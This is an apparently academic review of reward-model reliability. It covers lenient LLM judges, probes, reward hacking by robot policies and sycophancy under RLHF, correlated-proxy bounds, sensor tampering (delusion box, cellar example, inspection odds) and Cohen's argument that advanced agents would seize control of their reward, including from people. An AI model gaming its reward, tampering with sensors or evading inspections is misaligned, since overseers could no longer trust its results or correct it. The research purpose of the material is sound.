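Leniency matters most when successes are rare. Suppose an agent early in training succeeds in 10 runs out of 100, and each judge keeps the error rates it had on the full set. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted 97.5 percent of successes and rejected 80.3 percent of failures, so it would reward about 10 successes and 18 failures. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 91.1 percent of successes and rejected 88.9 percent of failures, so it would reward about 9 successes and 10 failures, despite being nearly 90 percent accurate.

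Sun and colleagues changed one input at a time to find out which cues the judges used. Showing three screenshots instead of five changed accuracy by less than half a point. Varying the number from one to sixteen changed it by two or three points, with no trend. Removing the agent's thoughts and actions lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average and changed 22.7 percent of the verdicts. By comparison, running the same judge twice on the same input, with some randomness in its sampling, changed 6 to 9 percent of verdicts.

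Sun and colleagues conclude that verdicts depend more on the agent's own narrative than on the screen, and that this explains the leniency. The evidence is somewhat mixed. Removing the agent's thoughts but keeping the list of actions lowered accuracy by only 1.8 points, so much of the useful text is a record of clicks and typing rather than a narrative. The tests also varied which screenshots the judges saw, but always included at least one. Still, the errors on the hard runs fit the conclusion, because judges were better at catching planning failures, which show up in the text, than failures of perception or action, which a judge has to find on the screen.

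In lens model terms, the agent's text is a valid cue on average, so accuracy drops without it. But the text is misleading in runs where the agent reports a success that did not happen, and it is written by the same agent that is being scored.

Adding more judges helped little. A majority vote of the top three was only about one point better than the best single judge, because the judges tended to be wrong about the same runs. On 99 percent of runs, at least one judge in the pool was right, but a vote doesn't show which one.

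The researchers also trained their own judges, called OS-Shepherd, on about 97,000 examples on which several strong models had agreed. Training raised the share of hard failures that the smaller judge caught from 14.1 to 57.6 percent, but lowered the share of hard successes it accepted from 97.7 to 66.3 percent. The average of the two rates rose only from 55.9 to 61.9 percent, so on these runs the judge mostly became stricter and only somewhat better at telling success from failure. On the full set, the same average rose from 79.4 to 86.3 percent. The small judge's main attraction is its price, since Sun and colleagues estimate that the 51,200 verdicts in a modest training run would cost about $4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $68 with the small judge.

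### Information that a judge has but does not use

When a judge accepts a failed run, it may have missed the evidence on the screen, or it may have detected it and given it no weight. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) distinguishes these possibilities by splitting the judge's side of the lens into two lenses. In the first, *encoding*, a language model turns the cues in a text into internal activations, and in the second, *readout*, it turns those activations into an answer. Psychologists have to infer both from a person's judgments, but researchers can inspect a model's activations directly. Laubrock did so with linear probes, simple classifiers trained to predict the correct answer from the activations.

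The main task was to tell whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Laubrock tested six base models, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and their post-trained versions, which developers had turned into assistants. He measured performance with *d*′, which is zero for a judge performing at chance. A *d*′ of 1 means that a randomly chosen AI text gets a higher "AI" score than a randomly chosen human text about 76 percent of the time. A negative *d*′ means that the judge tends to give human texts the higher "AI" scores.

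The probes worked well, with a median *d*′ of 1.35 for short chat messages, 2.66 for newspaper passages and 3.70 for textbook summaries. The models' own answers often had a *d*′ near or below zero. The post-trained Qwen3 8B had a *d*′ of −1.01 on the newspaper passages, so it gave the human text the higher "AI" score about three times out of four. A general preference for answering "human" cannot explain this, because it would shift every score equally and leave their order unchanged. On average, post-training lowered *d*′ by 0.34, but the effect varied widely across models and kinds of text.

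Laubrock also applied the lens model equation to the chat messages, using 34 properties of the text as cues. In four of the post-trained models, *G* was between −0.49 and −0.61. These models treated long words and nouns as signs of AI, but in this collection the human messages had more long words. After post-training, the models made a similar mistake when judging whether hotel reviews were genuine. They tended to judge long, detailed reviews genuine, though length and detail had almost no validity, and they made no use of first-person pronouns, the most valid cue.

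Post-training also improved answers on a task in which Laubrock asked the models whether negated statements were true, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes separated true statements from false ones perfectly in all six base models, but the Apertus base model's answers had a *d*′ of −0.88 and the OLMo 2 base model's had a *d*′ of 0.80. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, raised *d*′ to 4.54 for Apertus, the highest value possible in this test, and to 3.36 for OLMo 2.

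A model can represent a fact without using it in its answer. It computes an internal state for every token of the prompt at every layer, but the answer comes from the state at the last position. Information about a text therefore affects the answer only if positions after the text pick it up and training has given it influence there. A probe can detect the information even when these conditions aren't met, because the researcher fits it to the correct labels.

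To see where post-training acts, Laubrock copied internal states between each of two base models and its fine-tuned version, halfway through the network. In the authorship task, copying the states at the positions after the text transferred the whole difference in performance, while copying those at the text itself had no effect. For negation, the effect was less confined to later positions. In OLMo 2, copying the statement's states at one layer transferred 82 percent of the improvement, so fine-tuning had also changed how the model encoded the statement.

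The most direct lesson for reward models comes from a training experiment in which Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without about 2,000 correctly labeled examples of human and AI news.

| Test texts | *d*′ without the labeled news | *d*′ with the labeled news |
|---|---|---|
| News like the training examples | −0.30 | 4.28 |
| Newspaper passages from another source | −0.06 | 2.18 |
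| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 |
| Short chat messages | 0.04 | −0.58 |

Training on correctly labeled news made the model's judgments of chat messages worse than chance. The model had learned features that marked AI writing in the news, but in the chats those features tended to mark human writing. A reward model trained on perfect labels from one kind of task could fail in the same way on another.

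If the reward model's activations are accessible, the owner can add a probe to the audit, training it to predict the measured outcomes and testing it on hours held out from the sample. If the probe tracks the outcome much better than the score does, the fault is probably in the readout, and new sensors will not fix it. If the probe also does badly, either the cues are too weak or the model has failed to encode them. Laubrock studied fairly small models and no reward models, so applying the findings here is an extrapolation. The probe also needs representative training data, since one trained on news ranked the chat messages in the wrong order too.

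### Limits of the audit

The equation assumes that the judge and the environment both add up weighted cues. Suppose a meter shows how hard the pump is working. Heavy pumping means a drier floor if the valve points to the street and a wetter one if it points to the back corner. If the valve spends half its time in each position, the meter and the valve may each have no correlation with dryness. A reward model that combined the two correctly could have high achievement even though *R*ₑ, *R*ₛ and *G* all looked poor, and its skill would appear in *C*. Kaufmann and colleagues, in their introduction to the lens model, warn that it may be impossible to assess the importance of a single cue when cues interact like this. A single set of weights also misses vicarious functioning, such as relying on the strip only when the picture is black. The owner can add a term for each suspected interaction, or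 fit the regressions separately for hours with the lamp on and off.

The result also depends on the list of cues. Karelaia and Hogarth found a mean *C* of 0.13 in tasks where people had to work out the cues for themselves, compared with 0.03 where the experimenter supplied them. Reward models that read raw pixels or text also have to work out the cues for themselves, so they probably use some that nobody has listed. But a regression with many cues fits some of the noise in a small sample. Laubrock's 34 text properties gave an *R*ₑ of 0.56 on the 300 messages used to fit the regression, but only 0.40 on messages held out from it. And when two cues nearly always occur together, regression cannot show which of them the judge uses. Removing one cue at a time, as Sun and colleagues did, is a better test.

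The owner also has to repeat the audit on runs from the current agent, because the picture's validity of 0.72 was measured before anyone trained an agent against the score.

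## What optimization does to an informative cue

The owner's audit describes the agent's behavior before training. Training can then shift that behavior toward a misleading cue, and the size of the shift depends on which ways of getting the reward are easiest.

### The cheapest route to the score

The original hourly program gives a point when the float is down and the picture shows no water. Before training, an agent might leave visible water in 88 hours out of 100, pump the water behind the shelves in 10, and dry the whole floor in 2. It would earn 12 points, 10 of them while the floor was still wet. If training made both rewarded behaviors more common by the same factor, until the agent earned a point nearly every hour, the floor would be dry in about 17 hours out of 100 and water would stand behind the shelves in the other 83.

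This is cue substitution. It can happen whenever a wrong route to the point is easier than the right one, even if the agent intends no deception. A route can be easier because the agent already takes it often, as here, because it is simpler to learn, or because it takes less work, as when water runs along a floor channel instead of up to the street.

### How a penalty on distance reweights behavior

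Developers often limit how far training can move a policy by subtracting a penalty from the reward. Write *π*₀ for the starting policy, *π* for the trained one, and *y* for a whole attempt at the task. The training procedure then maximizes

E[*r*(*y*)] − *β* · KL(*π* ‖ *π*₀),

where the average runs over the trained policy's attempts. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(*π*(*y*)/*π*₀(*y*)) over the same attempts, and it is zero when the two policies behave identically. A small *β* means a weak penalty, so 1/*β* measures the optimization pressure.

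To find the best policy, define

*π*\*(*y*) = *π*₀(*y*) · exp(*r*(*y*)/*β*) / *Z*,

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for *r*(*y*) and substituting it into the objective turns the objective into *β* log *Z* − *β* · KL(*π* ‖ *π*\*). The first term does not depend on *π*. The second is never positive and reaches zero only when *π* equals *π*\*, so *π*\* is the best policy. In other words, training multiplies each behavior's probability by exp(reward/*β*) and then rescales.

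As optimization pressure rises from zero, an outcome becomes more common if its mean reward exceeds the average over all the behaviors it competes with, even if its mean reward is no higher than that of success.

Suppose a robot has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. It succeeds in 17.2 percent of attempts, opens the wrong drawer in 14.1 percent, and fails in some other way in 68.7 percent. The reward model scores these outcomes 0.64, 0.61 and 0.18, and for simplicity every attempt of one kind gets the same score. At 1/*β* = 2, the multipliers are about 3.60, 3.39 and 1.43.

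| | Score | Before training | 1/*β* = 2 | 1/*β* = 8.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.64 | 17% | 30% | 59% |
| Wrong drawer | 0.61 | 14% | 23% | 37% |
| Other failure | 0.18 | 69% | 47% | 4% |
| Average score | | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Correlation of score with success | | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.40 |

The shares of successes and wrong-drawer failures both grow at first, because both score well above the average of 0.32. The wrong-drawer share peaks at about 37 percent, when the average score reaches 0.61, and then slowly declines.

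In the last row, the cue is less valid, even though the reward model still scores each kind of attempt as it did before. The score was good for identifying clumsy failures, but training has removed most of those. Most of the remaining attempts are of two kinds that are hard to distinguish by score.

The outcome is worse if the wrong drawer scores higher than the right one. Suppose that 23.0 percent of the robot's attempts are initially successes scored 0.63, 16.6 percent are wrong-drawer failures scored 0.70, and the rest are other failures scored 0.13. At 1/*β* = 2, wrong-drawer failures rise to 30 percent, but successes also rise to 36 percent, so a developer who stopped there would see a higher success rate. At 1/*β* = 40, successes fall to 8 percent and the robot opens the wrong drawer nearly every time.

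### The same rule in chat models

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, apply this formula to sycophancy, a chat model's tendency to endorse a user's false belief. Under weak optimization, sycophancy grows if replies that agree with the false belief score higher on average than replies that correct it. The size of the shift depends on *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the starting share of agreeing replies, so the shift is small for a model that almost always corrects the user. Such reward gaps were common in their experiments and shifted the model's behavior in every configuration tested.

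Under strong optimization, the highest scores matter more than the average. Suppose corrections always score 0.5, while agreeing replies score 0.3 except for one in 20, which scores 2. Agreement has the lower average, 0.385, and at 1/*β* = 0.5 it becomes slightly less common relative to correction. At 1/*β* = 3, the odds of agreement against correction are five times their starting value.

Shapira and colleagues also show that selection without training has a similar effect. In best-of-*N* sampling, a model drafts *N* replies and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. With *N* = 16, a reply at the 99th percentile of scores becomes about 14 times as likely as before, while one at the median becomes about 2,000 times less likely, so whatever is overrepresented among the highest-scoring replies will dominate the output.

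### A robot that opened the wrong drawer

The drawer figures come from *CriticHack*, a study of what robot policies learn from visual reward models. The researchers determined what the robot had done from the simulator's record of joints and contacts, which the reward models never received. An attempt succeeded if the robot opened the middle drawer at least 54 millimeters. It counted as a wrong-object failure if the robot fell short of that but pulled the upper drawer, already partly open, more than 20 millimeters further.

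The robot's controller was a diffusion policy, a network that produces short sequences of movements by gradually removing noise from random numbers. It first learned from demonstrations, and each training run then gave it 5,040 scored attempts. The main reward model, Robometer, takes the instruction and eight video frames and returns a probability of success. The second, RoboReward-8B, is Lee and colleagues' model, which scores progress from 1 to 5. The researchers also tried the training recipe published with Robometer, which rewards progress at every step and ends the episode once the success probability exceeds 0.6. As a control, they trained the same policy with the same optimizer and budget, using the simulator's measurement of how far the middle drawer had opened as the reward.

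| Training reward | Runs | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-object failures (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 ± 3.4 | +10.9 ± 3.6 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 ± 4.7 | +11.6 ± 3.8 |
| Robometer's own recipe | 3 | +5.7 ± 3.2 | +11.1 ± 3.4 |
| True drawer opening | 5 | +13.9 ± 4.4 | +1.6 ± 3.6 |

Both outcomes rose in all five Robometer runs. Three more runs with Robometer and three more with the control gave a similar result, and over all eight pairs Robometer produced 8.3 points more wrong-object failures than the control. The policies had moved about equally far from the starting policy, so the difference does not come from one reward having changed the policy more. The difference also held when the researchers moved the 20-millimeter threshold anywhere between 5 and 40 millimeters.

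In a second set of runs, with a different starting policy and cabinet layout, the researchers compared each attempt before and after training. As the formula implies, training turned some failures other than choosing the wrong drawer into successes, and others into wrong-drawer failures. Of 2,560 pairs, 302 changed in the first way and 189 in the second.

The researchers then ran the policies on a real robot arm, with 120 trials for each condition and no further training. Wrong-object failures rose from 8.3 percent of trials with the starting policy to 24.2 percent after Robometer training, but only to 10.0 percent after training on the true opening. The 14.2-point gap between the two trained policies has a 95 percent interval from about 4 to 25 points, so its direction is clearer than its size. Success also rose, from 10.8 percent to 17.5 percent with Robometer and 20.0 percent with the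 control, so the success rate alone would have suggested that the Robometer training had worked.

The problem also occurs outside robotics. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that increasing model size and using "answer-aware" rewards reduced, but did not eliminate, reward hacking in language models that take both images and text.

### Why the accuracy figure looked good

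Robometer would also have passed the usual accuracy test, the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counted as half. A reward model that is no better than chance gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1. Robometer got 0.850 on the starting policy's attempts.

Since the failures are of two kinds, the figure is a weighted average:

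AUROC = *λ* · *A*(success against wrong object) + (1 − *λ*) · *A*(success against other failure),

where *λ* is the share of wrong-object attempts among all failures. Of the 424 failures, 72 involved the wrong drawer, so *λ* = 0.17. Robometer separated successes from other failures with an AUROC of 0.914, but from wrong-object failures with only 0.539. The weighted average is 0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.85. Even if Robometer had ranked every wrong-drawer attempt above every success, the overall figure would still have been 0.76.

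In the second set of runs, Robometer tended to rank the wrong drawer above the right one, with an AUROC of 0.372 between the two, while its overall AUROC was 0.813. Of the 16 attempts it scored highest, 13 opened the wrong drawer.

The fault lies in how Robometer interprets the frames, since the video shows which drawer moved. When the researchers changed the instruction to "open the top drawer", Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that had opened the middle one (0.75 against 0.60). With the instruction "pick up the cup", nearly every score fell below 0.02. Robometer's scores therefore depended on the kind of task but not on which drawer the instruction named. In terms of the lens model audit, the owner of such a reward model needs better training data rather than a better camera. The researchers recommend training on examples in which the robot performs the right action on the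 wrong object.

### Predicting the failure before training

The researchers fixed several predictions in advance, because a prediction is stronger evidence than an explanation fitted to finished experiments. In their second task, the robot had to place a bright red cube on a wooden block and leave a decoy cube alone. The starting policy had learned from 48 demonstrations, half of which stacked the decoy, and it mostly chose a cube by its position. A decoy stack therefore replaced a target stack, and the two competed with each other rather than with all the other attempts.

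Robometer gave higher scores to cubes taken from the second position. When the decoy was nearly the same red as the target, position affected the score more than the difference between the cubes did, so the rule predicted that decoy stacks would increase with the decoy in the second position and disappear with it in the first. A third design mixed the reddish decoy with a blue one and kept the target in the first position. The policy made one choice of position for both decoys, and Robometer's scores, averaged across the two, favored the target's position, so the researchers predicted no increase.

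| Position of the target | Decoy | Prediction for decoy stacks | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | near-red | increase | 20% | 69% |
| Second | near-red | no increase | 18% | 0% |
| First | near-red or blue | no increase | 18% | 0% |

All three predictions were right. In the first placement, training on true success removed the decoy stacks, so the reward, not the task, caused the increase.

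These results led to a check that a developer can run before training:

1. Run the starting policy once on the evaluation cases.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the candidate reward.
4. Reject the reward if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they compete with.

The check needs only 120 to 512 labeled attempts, while one training run uses 5,040, so people can label the videos by hand when no simulator is available. It predicted correctly in all nine studies in which the researchers trained the full policy, and they made seven of those predictions before training. It also fits the real robot's videos, where Robometer gave the starting policy's wrong-object failures an average of 0.59, compared with 0.10 for all attempts.

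Step 4 requires knowing which behaviors compete. In the second stacking placement, decoy stacks averaged 0.52, well above the 0.34 average for all attempts. A developer who compared them with all attempts would have predicted that they would become more common, but they disappeared. The researchers knew to compare them with target stacks because they had studied how the policy chose a cube. The check also covers only failures that already occur and that someone has thought to label. For example, if the cellar's agent has never touched the valve, no sample of its hours will include water being pumped behind the shelves.

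The formula predicted the direction of the changes more accurately than their size. With the full spread of Robometer's scores, and 1/*β* set to match the increase in score during training, it predicted rises of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 in wrong-object failures. The measured rises over the eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2. Reweighting can only redistribute behavior the starting policy already produces, whereas training also creates new behavior.

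A more restricted experiment avoided that difficulty. The researchers froze the robot's network and trained only the choice among 24 fixed noise patterns. In the 26 settings where they could compute a prediction, predicted and measured changes in wrong-object failures had a rank correlation of 0.89. Wrong-object failures clearly increased in 11 of the 20 training runs. Two drawer runs reached the stage at which strong optimization reduces success. In one, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54.

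### Removing the credit for the wrong object

A rejected reward has to change, because optimizing it more gently only slows the damage. In the second set of drawer runs, wrong-object failures had risen by 0.7 points after ten rounds of training, 2.0 after twenty and 3.8 after forty. Scoring each attempt under both the right and the wrong instruction and taking the difference made things worse, with an AUROC of 0.19 between successes and wrong-object failures. Another rule gave no reward whenever another drawer had moved more than a millimeter. But 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes had moved another drawer at least that far, and after training on this rule the robot succeeded in only 25 of 512 attempts.

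A small classifier trained on labeled outcomes did work. It gave wrong-object failures a mean score of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for all attempts, and training on its scores raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures. But it needed 384 labeled attempts for the drawer alone, and a new task would need its own classifier.

The researchers' preferred repair needs no labels. After each attempt, they copy the simulator's state, return every object the instruction does not name to its starting position, render the frames again, and score them with the same reward model. An attempt that opened only the upper drawer now looks like one in which nothing opened. The average score of wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27, so the reward passed the check.

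In three drawer runs, training on the re-rendered reward raised success by 14.1 points and changed wrong-object failures by 1.9 ± 3.7, about the same as training on the true opening. In the stacking placement where Robometer had failed, success rose from 19 to 82 percent and the decoy stacks disappeared. On the real robot, wrong-object failures occurred in 10.8 percent of trials, less than half the rate for the Robometer policies. In a control that rendered the final state a second time without moving anything back, the wrong-object failures returned in both tasks.

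The method depends on a simulator that can restore an earlier state and move single objects within it. A policy can train there and then run on a real robot, as these policies did, but nobody can reset a real cellar to see how the picture would have looked. Re-rendering also erases evidence of what the robot did to other objects, so the reward cannot penalize damage to them. The full training experiments cover only two tasks, with one to eight runs for each reward.

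### When a proxy fails away from the starting policy

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives a general account of rewards that look good before training. It defines a correlated proxy as a reward that has a positive correlation *r* with the true reward over the states and actions of some base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did. The owner's audit estimates *r*, with the agent's untrained behavior as the base policy.

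One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which an AI system controls a few of the cars. The true goal is a short average commute, and the proxy is the average speed of all vehicles. When humans drive, higher average speeds usually mean shorter commutes. But a car trained to maximize average speed stopped on the highway on-ramp, which kept highway traffic flowing freely while the cars behind it waited forever. Human drivers almost never do this, so a sample of their driving could not have revealed the problem.

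A small average error on familiar cases does not rule out such failures. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if a learned reward's mean squared error is at most 5 percent of the true reward's variance under the base policy, its correlation with the true reward is at least 0.95. The result does not cover blocked on-ramps, because the base policy never blocks them.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue more broadly that the risk depends on the agent's capability. They give conditions under which random or simple behavior is safe, but a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a fixed, imperfect objective about outcomes causes a catastrophe. Under these conditions, limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and yields useful results. Their main theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are statistically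 independent, so that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other. Human preferences have far more structure than this, so the theorem is a better guide to how a catastrophe could happen than to how likely one is.

Laidlaw and colleagues propose keeping the trained policy close to the base policy, but they measure closeness differently from the KL penalty above. Their measure compares occupancy, the share of time that each policy spends in each state taking each action. The *χ*² divergence is the average, over the trained policy's time, of the ratio between the two shares minus one. If *x* is the rise in the proxy reward, in standard deviations under the base policy, then the true reward rises by at least

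(*x* − √((1 − *r*²) · *χ*²)) / *r*

of its own standard deviations. For the cellar's reward model, *r* was 0.68. If training raises the score by one standard deviation and *χ*² is 1.21, the floor's true dryness improves by at least 0.28 standard deviations. If *χ*² is 4, the bound is −0.69, and the cellar could end up wetter than before.

Occupancy matters because small changes in action can add up. An agent that leaves one extra liter in the cellar each hour behaves almost normally in any single hour, but after some weeks the cellar is flooded, which never happened under the starting policy. Something similar happened in a simulator of diabetes treatment, where the proxy put weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that usually gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy left the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

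The experiments compared penalties in five environments. The figures are true rewards, so higher is better, and negative numbers closer to zero are better.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, KL penalty on actions | Proxy, *χ*² penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
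| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chat model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |
| Tomato gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every proxy led to reward hacking. The occupancy penalty prevented it in every environment and worked better than the penalty on actions. For the chat model, each reply is a single action, so closeness in occupancy and closeness in actions are the same, and only the switch from KL to *χ*² made a difference. The "true" reward in that row is itself a larger reward model. In the pandemic row, the best policy was far better than any policy close to the base policy, so staying close meant giving up a large improvement.

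These are also the results for the best penalty strength, which the researchers found by measuring the true reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, object that a developer who lacks the true reward cannot do this. They instead train the policy against the worst reward function that still has correlation *r* with the proxy. This gives a tighter bound,

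*r* · *x* − √(1 − *r*²) · √(*χ*² − *x*²),

which raises the guaranteed improvement in the cellar from 0.28 to 0.34 standard deviations. In the same five environments, their policies did better against the worst-case reward and stayed competitive on the true one. The method still needs a value for *r*, and Liu and colleagues know of no principled way to choose it without the true reward. They searched over several values and settled on figures between 0.3 and 0.9, depending on the environment. An owner who has walked through the cellar and measured the floor has at least an estimate.

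Both bounds apply only if the trained policy enters only states that the base policy sometimes enters, and takes only actions that the base policy sometimes takes in those states. Liu and colleagues found that policies trained with the earlier method violated this condition because the network that estimates how unusual a situation is had received too little training. Training that network longer made violations much rarer. The correlation measured in the audit does not limit how bad the true outcome can be in the violations that remain.

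## When tampering with a sensor pays

An untrained agent seldom tampers with sensors, so an audit of one will rarely include tampering. The owner of the cellar can still ask whether an agent that knew how to tamper would get more reward by doing so. The answer depends mainly on how much reward honest work brings, how long the tampering takes, and how long the agent can expect to go on collecting the reward.

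### The delusion box

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) reports a 2011 thought experiment by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau. Their agent may have a *delusion box*, a device between the world and the agent's senses. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program for the box, which can replace any observation with any other. The reward is part of the observation, so the agent can program the box to show it the maximum reward of 1 forever.

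Suppose the agent is unsure whether the box exists and gives it a probability *p*. If it tries to use the box, it earns 1 per step if the box exists and at worst 0 if it does not, so it expects at least *p*. If it works honestly, it earns an average of *r* if the box exists and at best 1 if it does not, so it expects at most *rp* + (1 − *p*). Trying the box must therefore be the better choice whenever

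*p* > *rp* + (1 − *p*), or *p* > 1/(2 − *r*).

With an honest reward of 0.8, the threshold is 1/1.2, or about 0.83.

This is the case least favorable to trying the box, since it assumes that honest work would earn the full reward if there were no box. If honest work earns 0.8 whether or not the box exists, the threshold falls to 0.8. If a failed attempt also loses no reward, the box is worth trying however unlikely it is to exist. Increasing the reward for honest work raises the threshold, to 0.99 when *r* is 0.99, but this may not prevent tampering for long, because the agent can explore until it is almost certain that the box exists.

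Hibbard notes that Ring and Orseau's arguments, though written formally, are not complete proofs. They also concluded that the box would be chosen by an agent that seeks a goal defined by its observations and by one that tries to predict its next observation, but not consistently by an agent that seeks knowledge. Hibbard's remedy is to define the agent's utility on its model of the world, a form of belief-based reward.

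### How long tampering takes to pay off

A delusion box works as soon as the agent switches it on, but most tampering takes time. Suppose the cellar's agent needs *k* hours to find the pump speed that pins the float down and to get the lamp switched off. It earns nothing during those hours and one point an hour afterward. If it pumps honestly instead, it earns 0.8 points an hour on average, because heavy rain sometimes floods the floor.

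Suppose honest work earns a reward of 0.8 per hour, while tampering takes *k* hours to arrange and then earns 1 per hour. Over *H* hours, honest work earns 0.8*H* and tampering earns *H* − *k*, so tampering earns more when *H* > 5*k*. If it takes ten hours to arrange, tampering earns more for any agent whose reward counts over more than 50 hours. For an honest reward of *r* per hour, the condition is *H* > *k*/(1 − *r*). The threshold is 20*k* when *r* is 0.95 but only 2*k* when *r* is 0.5, so tampering is worthwhile over shorter horizons on harder tasks, where honest work earns less.

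Many training methods have no fixed horizon and multiply the value of a reward by a factor *γ* for each step of delay. Tampering that takes *k* steps then earns the agent more discounted reward than not tampering if *γ*ᵏ > 0.8. This allows up to 22 steps with *γ* = 0.99, but only one or two with *γ* = 0.9. Making the agent more shortsighted is therefore a possible defense, which the Camera Dropbox experiments test in a small gridworld.

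Inspections also make tampering less rewarding. Suppose the owner notices the tampering with probability *q* as soon as it works, and if so stops all further reward. The condition becomes (1 − *q*)(*H* − *k*) > 0.8*H*. With *q* = 0.1, the horizon has to exceed 9*k*. With *q* = 0.2 or more, tampering does not increase the agent's expected reward at any horizon. Catching one attempt in five would therefore be enough in this cellar, as long as the agent cannot interfere with the inspection.

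### Tracing the incentive in a diagram

We can only do these sums for tampering that someone has already thought of. Everitt and colleagues use drawings called *causal influence diagrams* to search for opportunities to tamper. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its rewards, and circles for everything else. A solid arrow means one thing may affect another. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides.

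The agent has an *instrumental goal* to cause an event if it can do so and the event would raise its reward. On the diagram, influencing something can be an instrumental goal only if a chain of arrows runs from one of the agent's decisions, through that thing, to a reward.

To apply this to sensors, Everitt and colleagues let the observation depend on two variables. One is the state *S*, which includes the features that matter to the task. The other, written Θᴼ, describes how the sensor turns those features into an observation. If *A* is the agent's action, *O* the observation and *R* the reward, two chains lead to the reward:

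- *A* → *S* → *O* → *R*, in which the agent changes the world.
- *A* → Θᴼ → *O* → *R*, in which the agent changes the sensor.

The designer wants the agent to use the first chain, but both reach the reward through the same observation.

In one example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid and is supposed to bring diamonds to a goal area. It sees only four nearby tiles, and the reward function counts the diamonds in its latest view of the goal area. Walking onto a special tile adds a fake diamond to the view, which stays there as the agent moves, like a small picture taped to part of a camera lens. The agent gets the most reward by filling its whole view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area.

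The diagram can rule out an incentive but cannot prove that one exists, because an arrow means only that one thing *may* affect another. Suppose the owner of the cellar keeps a notebook of true water depths and never uses it in training. No chain leads from the notebook to the reward, so the agent has no reason to falsify it. If the owner later retrains the reward model on the notebook, that creates a chain. If whoever draws the diagram forgets an arrow, an unsafe sensor can look safe.

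A third chain can weaken the incentive to tamper. If the agent chooses its actions using the same observation that the reward function scores, arrows run from the observation to the agent's next action and on to later rewards, which gives the agent a reason to keep the observation informative. Suppose it tapes a photograph of a dry floor over the cellar camera. The picture now always passes, but the float still has to stay down. Unless the agent has another view of the water, such as a second camera of its own, it can no longer tell when to pump harder and will lose points.

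Sharing a sensor therefore helps only while the agent needs information to keep getting reward. With the float pinned and the lamp off, the agent gets the reward regardless of the water level, so it loses nothing by being unable to observe the water.

### A number on a box

So far, the agent has known that its reward depends on the signal. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) examines what an agent would conclude if it had to work out where its reward comes from.

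In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument with a magic box. The box displays a number between 0 and 1 that accurately measures how good the world is. A camera points at the display, a program reads the number from the picture, and the agent receives that number as its reward. This setup removes the usual difficulty of deciding what is good, leaving only the question of how the reward is connected to the world.

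After some time, the agent has a record of its actions and rewards. Two hypotheses explain it equally well:

- The *distal model* holds that the reward equals the number on the box.
- The *proximal model* holds that the reward equals the number the camera sees.

Cohen takes the names from a philosophical puzzle called the problem of distal content, and uses them much as Heider and Brunswik did. As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, the two numbers are the same, so no amount of ordinary experience can be evidence for one model over the other.

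The agent could test which model is right by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward would then depend on the number on the paper, because the program reads only the camera's picture. That result would refute the distal model, which the designers wanted the agent to believe.

Designers might try to prevent this by covering the camera during training and telling the agent that those rewards do not count. But they need some way to tell it, such as a button that cancels the reward, and the agent can then adopt a revised proximal model in which the reward equals what the camera records unless someone presses the button. Cohen and colleagues make the general point that if people send a large reward because something in the world pleases them, the agent may conclude that sending the reward is what pleased them, and no observation can refute that. Cohen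 allows that enough training with the camera covered might make the proximal model so complicated that the agent would stop considering it.

### Which assumptions carry the weight

The argument has six assumptions, which Cohen goes through in the interview:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its environment, including the origin of its reward, at least as well as a person does.
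2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It does not start out with an overwhelming bias toward the distal model.
4. Testing the two models costs it little.
5. Its possible actions are varied enough that some plan would give it lasting control over its reward.
6. It can beat less capable opponents in any contest that it is possible to win.

The first four assumptions lead to an agent that tests the models and then acts on the proximal one. The last two make this catastrophic, because such an agent would gain by taking control of anything that might ever interrupt its reward, including people.

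A developer has most influence over the third and fourth assumptions. Cohen expects the third to fail for a program that plays chess, because "I get reward for winning" is a much simpler hypothesis than one about a computer on Earth that simulates a chessboard, and moving pawns is a poor way to test which is true. He expects the fourth to fail for a shortsighted agent, because a test takes up a larger share of the time it cares about.

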